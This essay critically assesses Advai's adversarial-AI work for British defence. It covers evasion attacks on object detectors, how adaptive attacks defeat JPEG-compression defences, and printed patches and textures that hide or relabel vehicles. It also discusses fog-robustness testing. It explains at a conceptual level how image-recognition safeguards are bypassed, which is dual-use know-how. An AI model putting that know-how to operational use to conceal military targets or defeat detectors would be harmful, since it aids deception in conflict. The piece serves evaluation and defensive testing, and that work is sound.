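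White-box attacks can also lose much of their effect when the altered pictures are resized. When Winter and colleagues tried AFOG on DETR, the score fell from 80.3 for unaltered pictures to 13.2, but it recovered to 66.6 when they resized the altered pictures back to their original dimensions. A detector in the field often receives pictures that other software has resized or compressed, so an attack has to work after those changes.

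### JPEG compression as a defence

Advai's proposed defence, JPEG compression, exploits the same weakness. JPEG is the usual format for photographs on the web. Compression cuts a picture into small blocks and describes each one as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the amount of each pattern, most heavily for the fine ones, because people hardly notice their loss. Basic attacks put much of their change into fine patterns, as *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition by Interpolation Smoothing* (2024) illustrates, so the rounding removes much of the attack along with some harmless detail.

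Carruthers describes two ways to use compression. An operator can compress every incoming picture before passing it to the detector, or run the detector on both the compressed and uncompressed versions and treat a large difference between the results as a sign of tampering. Carruthers says the method was "highly effective" in restoring the detectors' performance, even for models that differed greatly in their vulnerability.

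*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) had proposed JPEG compression as a defence seven years earlier and tested it on small pictures and traffic signs. Compression worked especially well against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that will fool the model, because rounding can easily undo such a small change. Heavy compression also damaged the pictures in ways that confused the model. More importantly, the attacks in that test took no account of compression.

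Carruthers argues that the defence is "particularly promising" because attackers can't easily include JPEG in the calculations that produce their gradient, as they can with a rotation. The argument has some merit. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded amount unchanged, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. *Clipping free attacks against artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that its researchers could not model JPEG accurately with a smooth function, and that the attacks they built from an approximation were weak.

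But Athalye and colleagues had shown in the same year that attackers don't need an accurate model of JPEG. If g(x) is the compressed picture and f is the image model, the defended system computes f(g(x)). Compression is meant to leave the picture looking almost the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can treat compression as making no change when calculating how g(x) varies with x. The attacker compresses the current picture with the real JPEG software, computes the gradient of f at the compressed version, and applies that gradient to the uncompressed one. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many steps the errors matter little.

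Athalye and colleagues tried this and related methods on a published set of five defences, including JPEG, that transform a picture before it reaches a classifier. The strongest had kept accuracy above 60 per cent against its designers' own attacks, but Athalye's team reduced that accuracy to zero. The total change was about 1 per cent of the picture's own magnitude, though this measure allows some pixels to change more than others. The targets were classifiers, and a detector behind JPEG might resist the attack better at Advai's budget. Advai could have checked by running the same attack, which was six years old by then, but Carruthers doesn't mention such a test.

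An attacker can also replace the rounding with a smooth approximation and compute gradients through it. Richard Shin and Dawn Song did this, and their altered pictures resist compression to some extent, according to *Improving the JPEG-resistance of Adversarial Attacks*. But the attacker has to know the compression's quality setting. *Low-Mid Adversarial Perturbation against Unauthorized Face Recognition System* (2022) gives the example of an attack that works at quality 50 and fails at quality 75. Both papers promote rival methods, which creates some incentive to stress this problem.

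A secret or varying JPEG quality setting might therefore delay an attacker. However, Athalye and colleagues beat defences that rely on random changes. They averaged the gradient over many possible versions of those changes, and an attacker could average over quality settings in the same way. An attacker could also use only coarse patterns to alter the image, which JPEG largely keeps, although this sometimes weakens the attack.

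Comparing the answers for compressed and uncompressed pictures is the more promising use of JPEG. The 2018 researchers who approximated JPEG found that their altered pictures stopped working without compression, so a comparison would have caught them. But an attacker who knows about the comparison can add the two losses together and search for a picture that fools the detector with or without compression. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) develops an attack against defences that try to spot adversarial examples.

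Carruthers supports the comparison with a chart in which the mAP score rises as Advai removes more of the suspicious pictures. That would help someone cleaning a set of training pictures. At the base's gate, removing a picture also removes the van in it, which could help a driver get past unseen. The system would have to raise an alarm instead, and its usefulness would then depend on how often compression changes the answer for a picture nobody has tampered with. The post gives no figure for these false alarms.

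### Attacks designed around the defence

An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, using everything the threat model allows the attacker to know about it. Advai's reported test of JPEG compression seems not to have included one. Nothing in the post suggests that the attacker knew about the compression, and the argument that JPEG is hard to include in the gradient calculation implies that Advai left it out.

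Defences often pass easier tests but fail against attacks adapted to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences, accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018, that were said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven worked mainly by disrupting the attacker's gradient. Adaptive attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partly.

One defence recoded each pixel as a row of on-off switches, so that a small change in brightness would usually change none of them. Its designers' own attack left the model with 50 per cent accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the switches with smooth ramps when they computed the gradient, and cut the accuracy to 1 per cent with a limit on pixel changes half as large.

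They also list warning signs that a defence is merely spoiling the gradient. One is that black-box attacks, which don't use the model's gradient, do better than white-box attacks. This should never happen, because a white-box attacker can ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack. Carruthers comes close to describing this sign when explaining that the JPEG defence works only against attacks that use gradients and "may not be as effective" against an attacker who doesn't need them. Carruthers also acknowledges that such protections offer "only partial solutions", but the limit is more serious than the post suggests. An enemy with a copy of the model can choose either kind of attack, so the defence has to stop both.

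Other sources are similarly cautious. Winter and colleagues write that JPEG compression is not a complete defence and that developers must combine it with other methods. HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense*, a guide for people who test detectors on drone pictures, demonstrates the technique and warns that the underlying model can still be vulnerable. NCSC, which sponsored the study, cautions more generally in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* that many published defences "may be imperfect, or untested outside of the research domain".

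The defence with the best record is adversarial training, in which developers add attacked pictures to the training set with the correct labels. It was one of two defences in the 2018 group that did not depend on spoiled gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute its designers' claims. Even so, accuracy under attack was only 47 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Winter and colleagues tried adversarial training on detectors. Training YOLOv3 on pictures from the OSFD attack raised its score against that attack from 6.6 to 69.1, while its score on ordinary pictures fell only from 75.8 to 73.5. But the protection was partly specific to that attack, and the same model scored only 53.5 against a strong version of another attack, which swaps labels. Training on both attacks raised that score to about 65. Because the gains are large and the loss is small, a buyer would probably do better to ask a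 supplier about adversarial training than about JPEG. The benefit of training on both attacks also shows why testers need a varied stock of them, which is the best argument for paying a company like Advai to invent new ones.

### A captured laptop and a video feed

Advai's work at the military exercise Defence Cyber Marvel in early 2024 is a harder case, because part of the threat model is realistic and part is doubtful. The Army Cyber Association organises the exercise, which is a cyber-warfare competition. According to *Advai enlisted to teach Army Adversarial AI* (Carruthers, 2024), it drew more than 1,000 participants from the armed forces, government and partner countries, and Advai's staff were examiners.

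In that year's scenario, the teams had captured an enemy laptop containing object detection and face recognition models that the enemy could use to pick out allied bases, equipment and people. The teams had to exploit these models, partly by making the object detector fail. Sully said the company had enjoyed "sitting on the other side of the fence for a change". This supports the suspicion that the armed forces are interested in using at least some of Advai's knowledge as a weapon as well as for testing.

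The laptop makes white-box access plausible. With the model's files, the teams could compute gradients and rehearse an attack as often as they liked. But the enemy might notice that the laptop was missing and retrain the model, or the drones might run a different version. The attack would then have to transfer to a model the teams didn't have, and the results for TOG and OSFD suggest that it could fail or succeed almost completely, depending on the method.

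Getting the change into the picture is harder. Carruthers explains that for the demonstration in which the box around the general's face disappeared, Captain Abbygayle Kirtley, one of the organisers, set up a model to recognise a few members of the audience and then computed a "filter overlay" that stopped it from recognising them. An overlay of this kind changes the picture between the camera and the model. Having the laptop does not allow anyone to do this to pictures from the enemy's other cameras.

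RAND, an American research institute, studied the problem for the US Department of Defense. It considers attacks that alter every pixel impractical in the physical world, because an enemy probably could not inject noise directly into a remote sensor. It argues that the department should judge attacks by whether an enemy could carry them out and what they would achieve.

An enemy could use an overlay after breaking into the relay that carries a drone's video, or into the software that displays it. But someone with that much control could also cut the feed, replay old footage or replace the model. The special advantage of an overlay is that people watching the same video would see nothing wrong, which could be very useful to an attacker who wanted to stay hidden for weeks.

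An attacker altering live video at 25 pictures a second has 0.04 seconds for each one. AFOG takes about 1.5 seconds to attack DETR on a powerful processor, and OSFD took 44 seconds per picture on a weaker one in tests by Winter and colleagues. The attacker would probably have to compute one overlay in advance and use it for many pictures, but such universal changes are generally less effective than changes made for a single picture.

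An overlay also has to keep working as things move. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) point out in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* that attacks can be sensitive to an object's type, position, orientation and size. An audience member sitting still in front of a camera is an easier target than a vehicle driving away. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, describe attacks on video as largely unexamined, especially when the attacker has no access to the model. An enemy who can't reach the feed has to change the scene itself, for instance with a printed patch.

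### "Never once failed"

In the account of the exercise, Carruthers writes that Advai's researchers attack AI systems of every kind and have "never once failed" to find a weakness that someone could exploit. The claim is plausible but not very informative, because an attack on any classifier should succeed every time if it can change the image enough. Athalye and colleagues treat failure to do so as a sign that the attack is faulty. Yahn and colleagues tried the AFOG attack on twelve transformer detectors, and it reduced every detector's score by a factor of at least 2.5. A competent team with white-box access and control of every pixel should expect to find a weakness in any current detector.

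Whether a weakness is "exploitable" depends on the threat model, which Carruthers doesn't give. The post also omits how many systems Advai has attacked, how much access it had and how large its changes were. Advai sells tests for weaknesses, so it has a commercial interest in the claim, and client confidentiality makes the claim hard to check.

A customer also learns little from a test that every product fails. It would be more useful to know the smallest change to the image that broke each detector, how much access and time the attack needed, and whether it still worked after resizing and compression. Advai's ranking for the NCSC was a step in that direction, because it held the size of the change fixed and compared the damage.

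## Printed patches and textures that hide objects from cameras

A driver approaching the base's gate can't edit the camera's pictures but can stick a printed adversarial patch to the van. An adversarial texture serves the same purpose but covers most or all of the surface, as paint or fabric would. Dstl paid Advai to develop patches, and according to DASA's case study, Advai also developed textures.

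### From the image file to the object

The digital attacks on detectors changed every pixel in the picture slightly. A patch changes only the pixels that show it, but it can change them much more, to any colour that a printer can reproduce.

Printed patterns are difficult to make work because they change between the designer's file and the image the detector receives. Printing dulls some of the colours, and sun and shade change them again. A van turns or fabric creases, and then a lens and sensor turn the scene back into pixels. In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe a physical attack as a digital one with two extra conversions, from the file to the world and from the world back to a file. They consider the losses in these conversions often uncontrollable and unpredictable.

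Distance is a major reason these patterns fail. If a van two metres wide fills 400 pixels of the picture's width near the camera, each pixel covers 5 millimetres of the van. At ten times the distance, the van fills 40 pixels and each one covers 5 centimetres, so finer details of the pattern blend together. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (2020), Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues at FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, found that their patterns for ships were more robust to added noise and clutter than to a loss of contrast or resolution.

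### The published objective

The usual remedy is to design the pattern for many views at once. Let p be the pattern, x a picture that contains the object, and t a random view, meaning a particular distance, angle, light and so on. A(x, p, t) is the picture as it would look with the pattern on the object under that view. In general form, the designer's problem is to choose p so as to

maximise [average of L(A(x, p, t), y)] − b · N(p) − c · C(p),

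where the average runs over many pictures and many random views. L is the same loss as in the digital attacks. N(p) is a penalty for patterns that are hard to print, C(p) is a penalty for conspicuous ones, and b and c set the weight of each penalty. Researchers call the averaging "expectation over transformation". As before, software can follow the gradient, but now it adjusts only the pattern.

In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) used a version of this objective against models that decide whether a picture shows a person. They generated random views by tilting, stretching, resizing, brightening and creasing the pattern. Their objective also penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels and rewards resemblance to the starting picture.

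Averaging a detector's scores over several distances can change which pattern ranks best. For example, a detector might draw a box when its score for "van" is above 0.5. One pattern cuts the score to 0.05 at close range but leaves it at 0.90 at medium and long range. Another produces scores of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45 at those distances. The first looks far better in a close-up, but its average score is about 0.62, compared with 0.42 for the second, which hides the van at all three distances.

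A success rate per picture can make a pattern sound like much better camouflage than it is, because a drone takes many pictures and may need to detect the van in only one. Suppose a pattern hides the van in 70 pictures out of 100. If every picture were an independent chance, the van would stay hidden through ten pictures only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). The real figure would be higher because successive video frames look alike. An operator may also disregard a detection box that flashes up once.

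### What DASA reports about Advai's patterns

According to DASA, Advai's first projects aimed to confuse AI without people noticing. Sully says the company uses a "filter" to make a detector mislabel an object or miss it entirely. That is an odd word for a printed pattern, and the "filter overlay" at Defence Cyber Marvel was a change to the digital image. Sully may have been speaking loosely, since the passage is about physical patches, but it is unclear whether the van mislabelled as a tree was a real van with something stuck to it.

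For the second phase, Sully claims that Advai can create textures with either black-box or white-box access to the detector, and can make them resemble existing patterns. Black-box textures would be valuable because an army can't count on having a copy of the enemy's detector.

DASA gives no success rate, range or target model for any of this, and doesn't say whether Advai photographed printed patterns outdoors, used a simulator or edited existing pictures. According to the case study, Advai demonstrated its technology to the Defence Secretary, John Healey, and the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, at Wellington Barracks in March 2025. The demonstration is evidence of the ministry's interest, but not of how well the technology works, and DASA doesn't specify what the ministers saw. Anyone judging the claims has to rely on other researchers' measurements.

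### How often patterns hide an object

Lian and colleagues compared 23 published physical attacks on 48 detectors. They used CARLA, a driving simulator, because it is almost impossible to photograph two patterns outdoors in exactly the same light and from the same angle. The main test used 7,200 views for each attack, covering ten kinds of weather, five distances and a range of camera angles. They scored each attack by the percentage by which it cut a detector's recall, the share of objects the detector finds. If a detector finds 90 cars in a hundred without the pattern and 45 with it, the attack scores 50 per cent.

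Some attacks on vehicle detectors scored above 70 per cent and others never reached 20, while most attacks on person detectors scored below 20 per cent. Lian and colleagues think this is because the designers of the stronger vehicle attacks worked with three-dimensional surfaces, whereas most attacks on person detectors are flat patches that work only from certain positions. This gives some support to Advai's move from patches to textures.

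Most of the attacks worked poorly against the newest detectors, including recent versions of YOLO, and many did worse than in the papers that introduced them. These results are not enough for a buyer to conclude that an up-to-date detector is safe.

Lian and colleagues used existing patterns designed against other, generally weaker models, and did not design any against the new detectors. Their results may therefore understate how vulnerable the new detectors are. The same caution applies to DINO's resistance to digital attacks. However, the simulator leaves out the printer and the real camera, so it probably makes the attacks look more effective than they would be in practice.

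Adversarial patterns can work much less often in the physical world than in simulation. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) describes tests of patterns against face recognition, first in simulation and then on people. The patterns that ranked highest in simulation also ranked highest in the physical tests, but success rates fell, and in many cases the software still recognised the face. If the same holds for vehicles, simulation can help developers choose between patterns but won't reliably predict how often the chosen one will work.

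It is quite believable that Advai can make a vehicle disappear from a detector's output. But that would be true whether the pattern worked nearly every time or only on a clear day from a single angle.

### Why relabelling is harder

Making a detector label a van as a tree is harder than hiding the van from it, because the detector must still register an object and give it a particular wrong label.

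Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tried both aims on shore cameras that look out for hostile uncrewed boats. Reifschneider added the patches digitally to hulls in existing pictures and simulated glare, spray, blur and rough sea. Reifschneider sensibly didn't count boats that these conditions had already hidden, which would have inflated the results. A patch designed with full access to the detector hid 6 of 33 boats (18 per cent) from a small YOLO model and 8 of 35 (23 per cent) from a large one. These samples are so small that the first result would fit a true rate anywhere from about 9 to 34 per cent.

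None of the 420 relabelling attempts got a hostile boat labelled as a harmless one. The attempts reused the same few dozen pictures and one method of making the patch, so they are less conclusive than 420 independent trials would be. Reifschneider cites Shapira and colleagues, who used the same kind of loss function to get a car labelled as a bus and reported success in over 90 per cent of digital and physical trials. Success may have been lower for the boats because they were smaller targets and the detectors had seen few examples of them, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

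The difference between hiding an object and changing its label matters because cameras seldom work alone. If a patch hides a boat from the camera, radar still tracks it, and a simple check can raise an alarm when a radar track has no matching camera detection. A boat that the camera detects but labels as something harmless passes that check. Relabelling is therefore the more dangerous of the two abilities Sully describes, and its success rate would be the more useful one to know. It would also help to know which label the, patch produces, since a car and a bus look fairly alike to a detector, but a van and a tree presumably don't.

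### Patterns for a detector that the designer doesn't have

"Black-box" in Sully's claim could mean that Advai learns from a detector's answers or that it relies on transfer from substitute models.

*Patch of Invisibility* (2025), from Ben-Gurion University in Israel, describes a method that designs patches by learning from a detector's outputs. It searches images that a generative adversarial network (GAN) can produce. A GAN is a pair of models trained against each other until one makes convincing pictures, so the candidate patches tend to look natural. The method beat all the other black-box attacks in a comparison on five models. The abstract doesn't claim that it beat the two white-box attacks also tested, which suggests that access to a model's internals still helps.

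This approach suits a tester who has a supplier's product but not its internal numbers. It is much less useful against an enemy drone, because the designer can't see the drone's scores and has to rely on transfer.

Patches made to fool one detector often work poorly against another. Reifschneider's patches hid 18 to 29 per cent of boats from a YOLO model of a different size, about as many as with full access to the target model, but they hid only 5 to 8 per cent from a transformer detector.

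Løkken and colleagues trained a GAN to paint patterns on pictures of frigates so that a classifier would classify them as civilian. They first checked that pasting on a chequerboard or a piece of a cruise ship did not have the same effect. One of their patterns fooled the classifier it was designed for on five of six test pictures. It fooled a deeper classifier trained on the same pictures only once, and had no effect on three classifiers trained on a much larger collection of ships. Another deep network did unexpectedly badly, and they could not explain why. With only six test pictures, these results are no more than suggestive.

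Van Lier and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, used a faint digital overlay rather than a printed pattern. They trained an overlay on pictures of two vehicles and tried it on seven others, including a T-72 tank. It cut the detector's mAP by between 75 and 97 per cent on average, depending on the camera and the time of day. An overlay trained only at a range of 1,500 metres also worked from 1,000 to 4,500 metres. Shuffling that overlay's pixels into a random order reduced the cut in mAP to 16 per cent, so the effect depended mostly on how the pixels were arranged. Overlays were less effective when the team moved them between daylight video, daytime infrared and night-time infrared, each with its own detector, cutting mAP by between 2 and 42 per cent.

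| Pattern | Against the model it was designed for | Against other models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital hull patch, to hide a boat | 18 to 23% hidden | 18 to 29% within the YOLO family; 5 to 8% on a transformer | Reifschneider |
| Painted pattern on frigates, to get a civilian label | 5 of 6 pictures | 0 or 1 of 6 on most other classifiers | Løkken and colleagues |
| Faint overlay, to hide land vehicles | 75 to 97% of mAP lost | 2 to 42% lost with another sensor or time of day | van Lier and colleagues |

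The rows measure different things, so only the drop within each row is very informative. None of the three studies put a printed pattern in front of a camera.

Designers can improve transfer by targeting several models at once. *Improving Transferability of Physical Adversarial Attacks on Object Detectors Through Multi-Model Optimization* (2024) describes truck textures designed against three versions of YOLO together. They cut average precision to about 0.10, less than half the score with textures designed against a single model. Løkken and colleagues got a weaker result when they trained one pattern against four classifiers. Each classifier classified at least two of the six frigates as civilian but still classified at least one as military.

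Cools and colleagues are sometimes unclear about transfer. They conclude that patches transfer from older convolutional networks to vision transformers, with success rates from 40 to 99.97 per cent on four models. But they appear to have optimised a separate patch for each model, so the technique transferred rather than the patches themselves. That is useful to know, but it doesn't help someone who can't get hold of the target model. Their patches also took up 30 to 60 per cent of the picture's size, which makes them conspicuous.

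DASA's wording could mean that Advai can make a texture that hides a vehicle, outdoors and at a useful distance, from detectors it has never had access to, or only from detectors very similar to a model it has. The first would go well beyond most of these results, while the second would be much more ordinary.

### Textures that resemble ordinary camouflage

A pattern that hides an object from a detector can itself be easy to detect. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, built 24 patches to disguise buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone pictures, and found that the patches were on average 24 per cent more detectable than the vehicles they were meant to hide. Using such a patch may therefore reveal a vehicle's position to the enemy. *VFACamou* (2026), which proposes camouflage clothing against drones, notes that people easily notice such patterns.

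Sully's claim about textures that resemble existing patterns addresses this weakness, and other researchers are trying a similar approach. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes patterns built from a fixed palette of colours, which makes them more like existing military camouflage.

Requiring resemblance can weaken the attack. It means a larger penalty on conspicuous patterns in the objective above, and a designer with fewer patterns to choose from can never find a stronger attack than one who may use any pattern. The texture might lose little of its effect or most of it. This is another reason to want Advai's figures, ideally for conspicuous and discreet versions of the same texture against the same detector.

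### Testing one's own detectors and hiding from the enemy's

The contract papers don't show whether Dstl wanted Advai's patterns for testing or for concealment, because a pattern that hides a truck works the same way whoever owns the truck. The Voronoi paper describes such camouflage as both a potential capability for friendly forces and a threat in the hands of adversaries, and offers its patterns as a tool for testing one's own detectors.

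The case that defence needs attack research is strong. Testers and developers need a stock of attacks, as the results on adversarial training showed, and patch-detection software needs example patches. Trying attacks also shows a defender where not to spend money. Reifschneider's results suggest that, for those cameras, a radar check would counter most of the patches' effect, and that ordinary physical disguise is the bigger worry. Refusing to do this work would deprive an enemy of little, because many methods are already public. DASA also says Advai built a system for retraining AI models in the field, so at least some of the company's work was on repairing models.

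Sceptics could answer that the advances DASA praises are the ones that concealment needs. Someone hiding a vehicle from an enemy drone needs a texture that can be designed without access to the drone's detection model and that enemy soldiers won't notice. A ministry testing its own detector can usually give the tester the model, and doesn't much care whether the test pattern is conspicuous. Sceptics could therefore see "assurance" as a euphemism for research that helps one side fight.

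That argument is good but not conclusive. Suppliers may refuse to hand over their models, so testers need black-box methods too. A realistic test should also copy a competent enemy, who would try to avoid human attention. Good tests and good camouflage share so many requirements that nobody can infer the purpose from the technique.

Other countries' armed forces are more open about concealment. The Royal Military Academy's page *AI – Resistant Camouflage* describes a Belgian project, funded with €0.4 million from 2023 to 2027, to protect soldiers and equipment from detection by enemy AI. A photograph on the page shows a freely available detector easily finding soldiers in Belgium's new camouflage clothing. The paper by Cools and colleagues, which the project lists among its publications, can accurately be described as research on either concealment or defence. It presents patches as a danger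 to border security and law enforcement, and offers its results as a testbed for defensive research.

TNO's *ACROSS*, about a European project on adaptive camouflage, says the institute helps the Dutch ministry to detect things and also works on "the exact opposite". An article for the U.S. Naval Institute argues for updating dazzle camouflage to deceive algorithms. The Allies painted ships in dazzle camouflage in the First World War to make it harder for submarines to work out a ship's course.

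It is fair to call this a weapon aid because it helps an army survive while it fights, but hiding a truck is about as defensive as military work gets. Relabelling is more troubling. If image-recognition software can be made to classify warships as cruise ships, an enemy has a reason to stop trusting the label "civilian", which would put real cruise ships at some risk. The Norwegian researchers aimed for the "civilian" label, and Sully's remark about objects that become "something completely different" would also cover this kind of relabelling.

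Advai's patch work contributed to assurance only if someone tried the patterns on detectors that British forces use or plan to buy, and passed the results to the people who could fix the detectors. DASA doesn't report whether this happened.

Dstl could give an answer without releasing the textures themselves, by publishing success rates and ranges for a public detector. Reifschneider did something similar, publishing the success rates, test software and configurations but withholding the trained detectors and detailed patch templates, so that others could check the work without getting a ready-made attack. Dstl would have a good reason to refuse if the army meant to use the textures, since an enemy could judge from even a success rate how urgently to retrain its drones.

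## Fog, noise and damaged images: finding where a model stops being reliable

On most days, fog is more likely than an adversarial patch to make the camera at the gate miss a van, because an opponent has to make the patch. Blur, low light, a tilted camera and electrical noise in the sensor also cause unintended failures. Unfamiliar terrain is slightly different, because a sharp picture of it can still look unlike anything in the training data. A model that keeps its performance under such conditions has natural robustness.

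Advai tests for accidents as well as attacks. Advai's *Operational Boundaries Calibration for AI Systems via Adversarial Robustness Techniques*, an entry in the British government's catalogue of AI assurance techniques, distinguishes "natural, human-meaningful" weaknesses, which a person could guess in advance, from adversarial ones. Advai also uses attacks to set the limits of a system's ordinary use, which is a bolder step than using them to test its security.

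### Likely conditions and the worst case

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give exact definitions of the two kinds of robustness. Let E be the set of all pictures that a model gets wrong. Robustness to ordinary damage is the probability that a randomly damaged picture, x′, falls outside that set:

P(x′ is not in E).

Adversarial robustness is the probability that an undamaged picture, x, has no error within a distance e:

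P(d(x, E) > e),

where d(x, E) is the distance from x to the nearest picture in E.

The first quantity depends on how common errors are among the likely pictures, and the second on how close the nearest error is, however rare. If one in a million slightly noisy versions of a picture makes the detector miss the van, a test with random noise will almost never reveal it, but an attacker can still find it.

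A model can also do well against attacks but badly in poor weather. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested image classifiers on photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage. Adversarial training raised one classifier's accuracy under a small attack from 18.1 to 58.5 per cent but lowered its accuracy on the damaged photographs from 39.2 to 29.1 per cent. The classifier also lost about 15 points on undamaged photographs, so much of that fall was a general decline. But across the models they tested, fog and changes in contrast caused especially large losses.

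Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) reports that adversarial training with small perturbations helped more with damaged pictures than the alternatives did, but performance on fog and contrast got worse with every method. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) suggests a reason. Noise and blur mostly affect fine detail, and adversarial training makes a model rely less on it. Fog changes brightness and contrast over broad areas, so the same training helps little with fog.

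### Advai's five steps

Advai wrote its own catalogue entries, so they are a supplier's description of its service, not a government assessment. Together they describe a five-step procedure.

Advai starts by examining the data, since a model trained on few images of vans at night will probably miss vans at night. It then alters test pictures in ways that could happen naturally, for example by adding camera noise or changing the lighting. Advai's *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry* gives the example of foggy days in California, which are rare enough for a model to be poorly prepared for them. To find how much of a change a model can tolerate, a tester has to increase the change in steps and record the model's score at each one.

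In the third step, Advai attacks the model with optimised changes to trusted pictures. It then uses the failures to define the operating boundary, the range of conditions within which the model meets a stated level of performance. Finally, it recommends repairs and further checks. For example, a developer might add artificial fog to the training pictures, and the customer should have the model reassessed whenever the model or its data change.

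Advai leaves the customer to decide how much failure is acceptable, and lists the expertise this requires as a limitation of the approach. This division of work is sensible because a tester can measure how many vans a detector misses in fog, but only the base commander can judge how many misses the base can tolerate.

The entries are less careful about precision. Advai claims that adversarial testing confirms "the precise conditions" in which a system will be unreliable, but also says that the testing is not exhaustive. Advai's *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks* proposes operating boundaries to limit bias, with a similar caveat that the attacks may not cover all real-world scenarios.

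### The anonymous security client

Advai's account of an object detector for the confidential client in the security industry comes closest to a worked case. The detector had to find various objects in busy, low-quality pictures and withstand manipulation. Carruthers reports that Advai screened the labelled training data, tested how much disturbances reduced recognition, and analysed how an attacker might extract information from the system.

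The data had problems with balance and representation, and some misleading labels had hurt the model's performance. The model performed poorly on some objects and situations outside the range of its training data. Users could also get enough information from the system to reverse-engineer the model or work out some of the business logic behind it.

Besides physical protection, Carruthers lists several fixes. One was to add altered pictures to the training data, and another was to label "no-class" objects, presumably so the model would learn to ignore things it had no category for. Advai also recommended "scope modelling", which would let the system recognise a situation it wasn't built for. That would be particularly useful for unfamiliar terrain, because testers can increase fog in steps but have no obvious scale for the change from Salisbury Plain to a desert.

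These findings are believable and mostly ordinary. Checking the labels probably revealed as much about the model's accuracy as any attack did. But the account gives no scores from before or after the repairs and no operating boundary, so it illustrates the procedure without showing how well it works.

### How 400 vans blur a boundary

A boundary can look much sharper than the evidence justifies. Suppose, using invented numbers, the base commander requires the gate camera to find at least 90 per cent of vans, and a tester measures recall at five levels of fog with 400 vans at each level.

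| Visibility | Vans found out of 400 | Recall | Likely range of true recall | Meets 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 m | 384 | 96% | 94 to 98% | Yes |
| 500 m | 376 | 94% | 92 to 96% | Yes |
| 300 m | 364 | 91% | 88 to 94% | Unclear |
| 200 m | 352 | 88% | 85 to 91% | Unclear |
| 100 m | 312 | 78% | 74 to 82% | No |

The ranges allow for luck in which vans happened to be in the test. For a recall p measured on n separate vans, the usual 95 per cent margin is

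1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.9 and n = 400, it is about 0.03, or 3 points either way.

The boundary could be anywhere between 500 and 100 metres. Drawing a straight line between the results at 300 and 200 metres would put it at about 267 metres, but the data don't justify that figure. True recall could be 88 per cent at 300 metres, in which case the camera already fails there, or 91 per cent at 200 metres, in which case it still passes. A cautious commander would rely on the camera only down to 500 metres, even though it probably works in somewhat thicker fog.

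Cutting the margin to 1 point would take about 3,500 vans per level. The vans also have to be separate cases, because ten frames of the same van provide much less information than ten different vans. A margin based on 400 detections from a short video could therefore be far wider than 3 points.

Conditions can also occur together, and five levels each of fog, darkness, blur and rotation make 625 combinations. Testing 400 vans in each would take 250,000 test cases. Simulation makes this practical, because software can add any amount of fog to a picture and reuse the boxes people have already drawn. Using the same 400 vans at every level also measures the drop in recall between levels more precisely. Some uncertainty remains about whether recall is above 90 per cent, because the 400 vans may be easier or harder to detect than the ones that turn up at the gate.

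The idea of a boundary also assumes that performance falls steadily as conditions worsen. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) supports this for most kinds of artificial damage, with similar declines in four detectors. But the condition that limits a system may not be the one its buyer worries about. In *REOBench* (2025), which tests models on overhead images, haze cut one detector's mAP from 62.3 to 59.3, while changes of scale cut it to 51.6. The comparison is rough because haze and scale have no common unit, but anyone buying a detector for drones should ask about altitude as well as weather.

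### Does simulated fog predict real fog?

Simulated tests are useful only if a model that fails in artificial fog also fails in real fog of about the same thickness. The usual simulation is simple physics. Fog blocks some of the light from an object and adds its own pale glow, so

new pixel value = w × old value + (1 − w) × A,

where A is the brightness of the fog and w is the share of the object's light that gets through. That share is about exp(−3s/V) for an object at distance s when the visibility is V. If a van is 50 metres away and visibility is 165 metres, w is about 0.40. With A at 0.80, a dark pixel on the van rises from 0.20 to about 0.56.

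*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) used this model to produce the same simulated street scenes in clear air and at three densities of fog. A detector trained on clear pictures found 62 per cent of the vehicles in clear air, 56 per cent at a visibility of 165 metres, 44 per cent at 100 metres and 25 per cent at 50 metres. Some of the loss was unavoidable, because the test counted vehicles up to 100 metres away. But detectors trained separately for each fog density found 64, 67 and 59 per cent, so most of the missed vehicles were still detectable.

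Panwar and colleagues both trained and tested the detectors in simulation, and they warn that anyone using their results should check them against real measurements. This weakens the seemingly strong support their results give to Advai's advice to train on artificial fog.

Mohamed and Huang (2026) made that check in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*. They trained detectors on 270,000 street pictures, either clear or with artificial fog, and tested them on 1,140 pictures of real fog. The detector trained on clear pictures scored an mAP of 0.065. The two trained on artificial fog scored 0.063 and 0.059, so the artificial fog had not helped. A second comparison, with artificial fog from another research group, also showed no benefit.

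All these scores are very low, partly because the real pictures came from a different region from the training pictures. Training on about 800 of the real foggy pictures raised the score to roughly 0.26, though some of that gain must have come from learning the new surroundings. Training on artificial fog before real fog helped a little, but only after Mohamed and Huang raised the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. The best result was 0.267, compared with 0.255 for real fog alone. Advai's advice may therefore be worth following, but it doesn't remove the need to collect real pictures.

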